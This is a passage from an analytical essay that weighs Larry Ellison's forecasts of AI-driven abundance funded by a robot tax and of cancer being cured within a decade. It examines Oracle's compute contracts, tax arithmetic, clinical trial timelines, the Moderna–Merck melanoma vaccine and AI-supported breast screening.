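Customers must pay the prices they have agreed to, so a fall in prices would at first hurt Oracle mainly when contracts came up for renewal. In the summer of 2026, renewal prices were 20% higher than before, which was good for Oracle but bad for anyone hoping for cheap AI.

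Better algorithms can also make AI cheaper by getting more out of the same chips. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI's abilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

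Performing 10²⁶ operations takes surprisingly little computing capacity next to what Oracle is building. If a modern GPU does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about 28 million GPU-hours. The 131,000 GPUs that Oracle delivered to Abilene over the summer could do them in nine days. At the $3 to $4.30 per GPU-hour estimated for OpenAI's contract, they would cost roughly $80 million to $120 million. OpenAI has promised Oracle an average of $60 billion a year.

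OpenAI's training runs may be much larger than Anthropic's, and developers also need chips for experiments. Even so, the training runs that produce finished models probably account for a small part of such a contract. Oracle says its growth comes from demand for both training and "inferencing", which means running a trained model to answer people's requests. Oracle therefore needs people to use AI a great deal, which gives Ellison a stake in the first step of his forecast.

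Algorithms can also reduce the computing needed for inference. If a developer can answer a request with a fifth of the chips, it needs fewer chips in total unless requests grow at least fivefold. The public gains either way, but Oracle gains only if use grows faster than efficiency. The higher renewal prices suggest that use had grown faster up to October 2026. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But Oracle has signed leases as long as 18 years, and nobody can know how much computing an AI model will need when they end.

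Kaplan has his own interests. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to show that it could build leading models cheaply. The operation counts are more useful than his general view of algorithms, because Anthropic would take a serious legal risk by publishing false counts before a share sale.

### Whether companies that use AI make more profit

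The third step, higher profits, was still uncommon in the summer of 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, even a very small one, and that the share had not grown. The figure is more believable because McKinsey sells advice on AI and would presumably have preferred a higher one.

AI may still be useful to the other 63% in the survey. If two rival companies each use AI to save $10 million, and competition forces both to cut their prices by the same amount, their customers are $20 million better off but neither company makes more profit. That helps the second step of Ellison's forecast but hurts the fourth, because there is no extra profit to tax.

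Oracle can wait some years for AI users to become more profitable, as long as they keep paying developers and investors cover any gap. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, quotes an economist who says AI profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers." That fairly describes a company like OpenAI if it has to raise money to pay its suppliers. But this funding can't last for the full length of Oracle's contracts, because businesses won't keep buying AI year after year unless it earns or saves them more than it costs.

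### What a robot tax would tax

Ellison wants to tax the economic value that robots produce, which no tax office can measure directly. If an accountant finishes a job in half the time with an AI assistant, the invoice doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. A legislature would have to tax something it can count, such as machines, payments for computing or company profits.

Of these, a tax on payments for computing would fall most directly on Oracle's business. At 10%, it would add $6 billion a year to OpenAI's average bill if the contract made the customer pay. If Oracle had to pay, the tax on the hypothetical $6 billion contract would be $600 million, or half of Oracle's profit on that contract. On new contracts, customers would probably bear most of the tax, because every provider would face it and raise prices. AI would then become more expensive, which works against the second step.

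Oracle would pay most of any increase in taxes on profits only after its equipment spending falls. US law lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it, and Oracle plans to spend far more on equipment in fiscal 2027 than it will earn in profit.

The US tax system now favors machines over workers, since it taxes wages through income and payroll taxes but lets companies write off machines immediately. Ellison's proposal would reverse that. This would be a large change, but on its own it might only replace revenue that governments had lost.

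Suppose AI replaces an employee who cost $200,000 a year, of which the government collected 30%, or $60,000. Taxing the AI's work at 30% would raise the same $60,000, leaving nothing extra to pay out. To give the former employee $50,000 as well, the government would need $110,000, a tax of 55%. If the AI produced twice as much as the employee had, 27.5% would be enough. The plan therefore requires either very high taxes or a lot of extra output, and Ellison is counting on the extra output.

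Reports of Ellison's talk mention no tax rate, bill or cost estimate that he or Oracle supports. Oracle's annual report lists higher taxes and the loss of tax incentives among the risks to its business, and the company had recently won its 12-year tax break in Michigan.

These facts don't contradict Ellison, because a company can accept the same tax breaks as its competitors and still favor a tax on all of them. But supporting a robot tax with no rate attached doesn't commit him to any amount. Backing a specific bill that would take several billion dollars a year from Oracle would be much better evidence that he meant it.

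### Other people's forecasts and interests

Some other AI executives have proposed a specific tax rate. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all American adults. He also proposed a 2.5% tax on privately held land. At $130 a share, Oracle was worth about $394 billion, so it would owe $9.9 billion a year under the company tax. Ellison would bear about $3.8 billion of that, well above the $2.3 billion he receives in dividends. OpenAI, at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, would owe about $31 billion.

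Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a smaller tax in a May 2025 interview with Axios, in which he also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He said AI companies might give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models, and acknowledged that this would be against his own economic interest. That makes his proposal better evidence of sincerity than Ellison's general support for a tax. But 3% of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, or less than $6 a year for each American adult. A tax on AI developers alone can't pay for a high income unless their revenue grows many times larger.

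Elon Musk was using the phrase "universal high income" by 2023. His agreement with Ellison adds little support for the prediction of abundance, because Musk's companies sell AI and are developing humanoid robots.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who has no comparable business to promote, expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do by the savings on that work. The method is sound, but he used studies of AI systems from 2023 or earlier, which could do far fewer tasks than those of 2026. An economist can also become attached to a published forecast, even without a financial stake in it.

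Or-El, who reported the talk, offers a different defense of Ellison. She points out that self-driving cars and chatbots that hold personal conversations would have sounded like science fiction a few decades ago. That is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds strange, but it doesn't help much in choosing between forecasts, because many other predictions that sounded like science fiction never came true. Universal income would also require a legislature to redistribute income, which self-driving cars and chatbots did not.

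Economic growth will be a better test of the early steps than Oracle's results or the number of executives who agree with Ellison. The US economy normally grows by 2–3% a year, which doubles output in about 25 to 35 years. Doubling it in ten years would take growth of about 7% a year. Acemoglu's estimate implies less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year, so a few years of official statistics should be enough to tell which is closer.

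## How Oracle's position bears on the cancer prediction

Oracle rents computing power to companies that look for cancer drugs and sells software to companies that test them. But most of the time it takes to turn a promising drug into a cure is spent treating patients and waiting to see whether they stay well, and Oracle's products can't speed that up much. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that entered human trials at the end of 2026 would be approved in mid-2037, after both of Ellison's dates.

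### What "gone" could mean

A type of cancer could be "gone" because people no longer get it, because doctors cure those who do, or because a drug controls it for the rest of a patient's life. These outcomes take very different amounts of time to confirm.

Prevention takes the longest. Vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, went on sale in 2006, and England began offering one to schoolgirls in 2008. In 2021, 13 years later, researchers reported that cervical cancer rates were 87% lower among women who had been eligible at 12 or 13, and those women were still only in their twenties.

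Doctors often use five years without disease as a working definition of a cure, although some cancers, including many breast cancers, can return much later. By that standard, patients would have to finish treatment by October 2031 to count as cured in October 2036. The Argument, an online magazine, raises the possibility of a stricter standard, under which cancer survivors should be as likely to live another five years as people who never had cancer.

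Control is the easiest version of the prediction to achieve and the most likely to come true by 2036, although Ellison seems to have meant a cure. For example, imatinib, a pill that US regulators approved in 2001, turned chronic myeloid leukemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients live with for decades. Many of them still have leukemia and take the pill.

### The stages and Oracle's part in them

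A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety and dose in a few dozen people, Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and Phase 3 usually compares it with the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

| Stage | Average time | Cancer drugs that get through | What Oracle sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a treatment | Several years | Very few | Computing |
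| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 49% | Trial software and help finding patients |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 25% | The same |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 48% | The same |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 92% | Little |
| Delivery worldwide | Often decades | | Hospital records, but no drugs or factories |

The trial and approval figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group. The times are averages for all diseases, but the success rates are for cancer alone.

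Multiplying the four rates gives 5.3%, so about one in 19 cancer drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) put the figure at 3.4% for an earlier period. Most of the drugs that succeed don't cure anyone. Fojo and colleagues (2014) looked at 71 drugs that US regulators had approved for solid tumors since 2002 and found a median survival gain of 2.1 months.

AI may be improving these odds. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed Phase 1. If 85% of cancer drugs passed Phase 1 and the later rates stayed the same, 9.2% would reach the market instead of 5.3%. About 40% of the AI drugs had succeeded in Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate across all diseases, but only about ten drugs had got that far, so the true rate could easily be much higher or lower.

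At the discovery stage, a developer that rents Oracle's chips to search for drugs pays the same whether or not it finds one. Oracle has a more direct interest in trials. *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 October, a week before Ellison spoke, Oracle announced a non-binding agreement with the drugmaker AstraZeneca to find trial patients sooner. Oracle would supply computing, AI tools and hospital data without patients' names. The first project concerns high blood pressure in Abu Dhabi, and cancer is listed for later.

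So Ellison had a commercial reason to talk about recruiting trial patients, but also a good medical one. Stensland and colleagues (2014) found that about one in five adult cancer trials ended early, most often because they couldn't find enough patients.

### How much time faster recruitment could save

The table is for a drug that starts Phase 1 at the end of 2026. It is based on recruitment taking up 40% of the 9.2 years that an average drug spends in trials. That figure of 40% is a guess, and the actual share varies a great deal with how rare the cancer is.

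| Case | Years to approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average pace | 10.5 | Mid-2037 |
| Recruitment takes half as long | 8.7 | Late summer 2035 |
| Recruitment takes no time at all | 6.8 | Autumn 2033 |
| As fast as imatinib | 2.9 | Late 2029 |

Halving recruitment time would save nearly two years, which is a lot for patients who are waiting. It would also move an average drug from just after Ellison's ten-year limit to just before it. But even with instant recruitment, the drug would miss his five-year date, October 2031, by about two years. Apart from rare exceptions like imatinib, any new treatment that helps patients by 2031 is probably already in trials, and researchers designed most of those before the best AI systems of 2026 existed.

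The drug rentosertib is a similar case. AI seems to have shortened the search for it considerably, but the trials are taking nearly as long as usual. The drug is being tested for a disease that scars the lungs, not cancer. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The company got from there to human tests in about two and a half years, and those tests began around the end of 2021. It gave the drug to the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would put it between September 2029 and September 2030, about eight or nine years after the first human tests.

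### The melanoma vaccine

Five days before Ellison's talk, Moderna and Merck reported the full, positive results of a Phase 3 trial of intismeran, a vaccine that they make separately for each patient, much like the one Ellison had described at the White House in January 2025. The companies sequence a patient's tumor, and an algorithm picks up to 34 mutations for the immune system to attack. The patient then gets injections of mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, to show the immune system what those mutations look like. *First positive phase III trial data for an individualised mRNA-based neoantigen therapy*, from ESMO, Europe's main society of cancer doctors, describes the result as a first for this kind of treatment.

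*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) describes a trial of the vaccine in 1,137 patients whose surgeons had removed all visible melanoma, a skin cancer. Two-thirds of the patients got the vaccine plus pembrolizumab, a standard immune drug, and the others got pembrolizumab and a placebo. The vaccine group had a 42% lower risk of the cancer returning or of death. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group.

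So for every 100 patients who got the vaccine, about 12 avoided a recurrence or death within two years, and about 18 had one anyway. This is a large benefit for a cancer drug, but it does not eliminate melanoma. Park's *A Personalized Cancer Vaccine Lowers Melanoma Recurrence by 42%* (2026) notes that the treatment was still experimental. An earlier, smaller trial had raised hopes of a bigger effect, with a 49% lower risk in the five-year results reported in Clinical Research News' *Moderna and Merck Report Five-Year Melanoma Data* (2026). Steinzor reports that Moderna's shares fell 21% after the Phase 3 release, and that analysts at one bank thought immune drugs given before surgery might do as well for less money.

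The trial also helps show how much time faster recruitment can save. It began in July 2023, and the companies announced in August 2026, 37 months later, that it had succeeded. The full results rest on a median follow-up of 24.6 months. Even if doctors had enrolled all 1,137 patients on the first day, following them for that long would have taken about two years, so faster recruitment would have saved about a year at most.

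Stopping sooner would have been a mistake, because the two groups did equally well during the first six months, while patients were still getting their injections. Afterwards, the vaccine group's risk was 58% lower. After three years, too few patients had died for researchers to tell whether the vaccine helps people live longer.

Other cancers will take more time. Merck lists nine Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials of the vaccine, including some in lung, bladder and kidney cancer. Melanoma was a favorable place to start because it usually has many mutations and often responds to immune drugs. Many common cancers, including most prostate and pancreatic cancers, respond much less to those drugs.

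### Finding cancer earlier

Ellison also expects better diagnosis to help, and AI has already done well in a large trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women who were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, AI scored each scan for risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists.

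Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings tend to be more dangerous. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, so hospitals can at least screen as well with fewer staff.

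Screening doesn't make cancer go away, though, and at first it raises the number of diagnoses, because doctors find tumors that would otherwise have been found years later. It saves lives only if earlier treatment works better, and nobody has yet shown that finding extra cancers with AI reduces deaths.

Follow-up slowed this trial more than recruitment did. The researchers enrolled all the women in about 20 months, by the end of 2022, but they had to wait two years after each woman's scan to see which cancers the screening had missed. They published the full results in January 2026.

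### Where the bottleneck moves

Scientists outside medicine also report that AI speeds up generating ideas more than testing them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

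The survey relies on scientists' accounts of their own work and covers many fields besides cancer. Most of its authors work for Google, which sells AI, so they had more reason to publicize the hours saved than the growing backlog. That makes the backlog finding a little more believable.

If hospitals can test only a limited number of drugs, anyone who wants more cures has reason to work on trials, as Ellison says he is doing. Suppose AI doubles the number of promising cancer drugs from 150 a year to 300, but hospitals can test only 100. The backlog of untested drugs would then grow by 200 a year instead of 50, and patients would get hardly any more treatments unless AI also picked better candidates.

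But the same finding makes his dates less likely. If testing is the bottleneck, rapid progress in AI won't bring a cure equally fast, because much of the testing is waiting to see what happens in patients' bodies. Ellison's remedy, better recruitment, would shorten only part of that wait. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, thinks discovery still depends on some kinds of work that AI may not do well yet.

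Many scientists are more hopeful. *Science at the Frontier* (2026) reports that 98% of the academics who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and Liao, Shan and Chatterji, who wrote the paper, all work for OpenAI, so the high figure isn't surprising. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Someone could expect AI to speed up discovery and still think Ellison's dates are far too early.

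### Whether very good drugs could skip the wait

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, made the best argument for a short timetable in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that regulators could approve a much better drug far sooner. He thought powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, and that cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more.

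The statistics support him on trials. Researchers have to wait until enough patients have relapsed or died to be sure that the two groups really differ. For a trial with two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect, a standard formula gives:

Relapses or deaths needed = 42 ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the risk on the new drug divided by the risk on the old one, and ln is the natural logarithm.

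| Cut in risk | r | Relapses or deaths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | about 840 |
| 42% (the melanoma vaccine) | 0.58 | about 140 |
| 80% | 0.20 | about 16 |

A trial needs about one-fiftieth as many relapses to show that a drug works if the drug cuts the risk of relapse by 80% rather than 20%, so it can enroll far fewer patients or finish much sooner. Imatinib worked so well that it went from its first human trial to approval in under three years. Regulators may also accept faster measures. In 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 12–0 in favor of letting companies seek early approval for drugs against myeloma, a blood cancer, by showing that sensitive tests could no longer find cancer cells.

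Drugs like imatinib are rare. Chronic myeloid leukemia depends on a single faulty gene in nearly every patient, whereas most common tumors have many mutations and evolve resistance to drugs that work at first. Doctors also have to wait to learn whether a vanished tumor will come back. For Ellison to be right by 2036, AI would probably have to find dozens of drugs as good as imatinib by the early 2030s, for cancers that are much harder to treat. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics faster than almost anyone expected, so it would be unwise to rule this out. But as of October 2026, the strongest new trial result was a 42% cut in risk in one cancer.

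### Doctors and AI executives

The debate intensified sharply in November, after Ellison's talk. In a video for investors in Anthropic's coming share sale, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, said curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years was impossible. Lauterbach was rejecting a broader claim than Ellison's, which is limited to most types of cancer.

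Drug company executives and medical experts object in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that AI can't bypass trials and regulators. Anthropic's founders told investors that their AI can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. That does save time, but only months in a process that lasts about ten years.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, makes a broader case in the paper *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*. She told the Center for Humane Technology that the promise of superintelligence curing cancer doesn't hold up under scrutiny, although she thinks AI could transform medicine. She has her own commitment in this debate, because she works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

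Cancer specialists tend to be enthusiastic about particular uses of AI but doubtful about a general cure. In *Will AI cure cancer?*, Longworth (2026) reports from a health conference where cancer leaders discussed AI's promise for early detection, drug discovery and personalized care, along with the obstacles to getting it to patients. She answers the title's question in her headline with "probably not". Georgina Long, the oncologist who led the melanoma vaccine trial, said its results could make "a foundational shift" in treating earlier-stage melanoma, but she pointed out that they apply only to patients whose tumors surgeons had completely removed.

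The two sides partly mean different things by "curing cancer." The Argument points out that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses the phrase to mean tools that speed up drug discovery and gradually lead to new treatments. Most oncologists would probably accept that prediction, but few would accept that most cancers will be gone by 2036.

### Reaching the whole world

Ellison promised that the cure would reach everyone, which may be the hardest part of his forecast. The HPV vaccine prevents cervical cancer, costs little in poor countries and needs only one or two injections, but by 2024, 18 years after it went on sale, about 31% of the world's girls had received a dose.

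Governments can move faster in an emergency. Roughly two-thirds of the world's people got a COVID-19 vaccine within two years of the first approvals, but factories could make those vaccines in large, identical batches. Each patient's personalized cancer vaccine requires surgery, tumor sequencing, its own production run and up to nine injections, alongside an expensive immunotherapy drug. Doctors diagnose about 20 million new cancers a year, many of them in places with few surgeons or laboratories.

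Oracle's software could help hospitals there keep track of patients and enroll them in trials. Someone would still have to train the surgeons, build the laboratories and pay for the drugs. If a curative treatment won approval in 2033, the world would have three years to do all this before Ellison's deadline.
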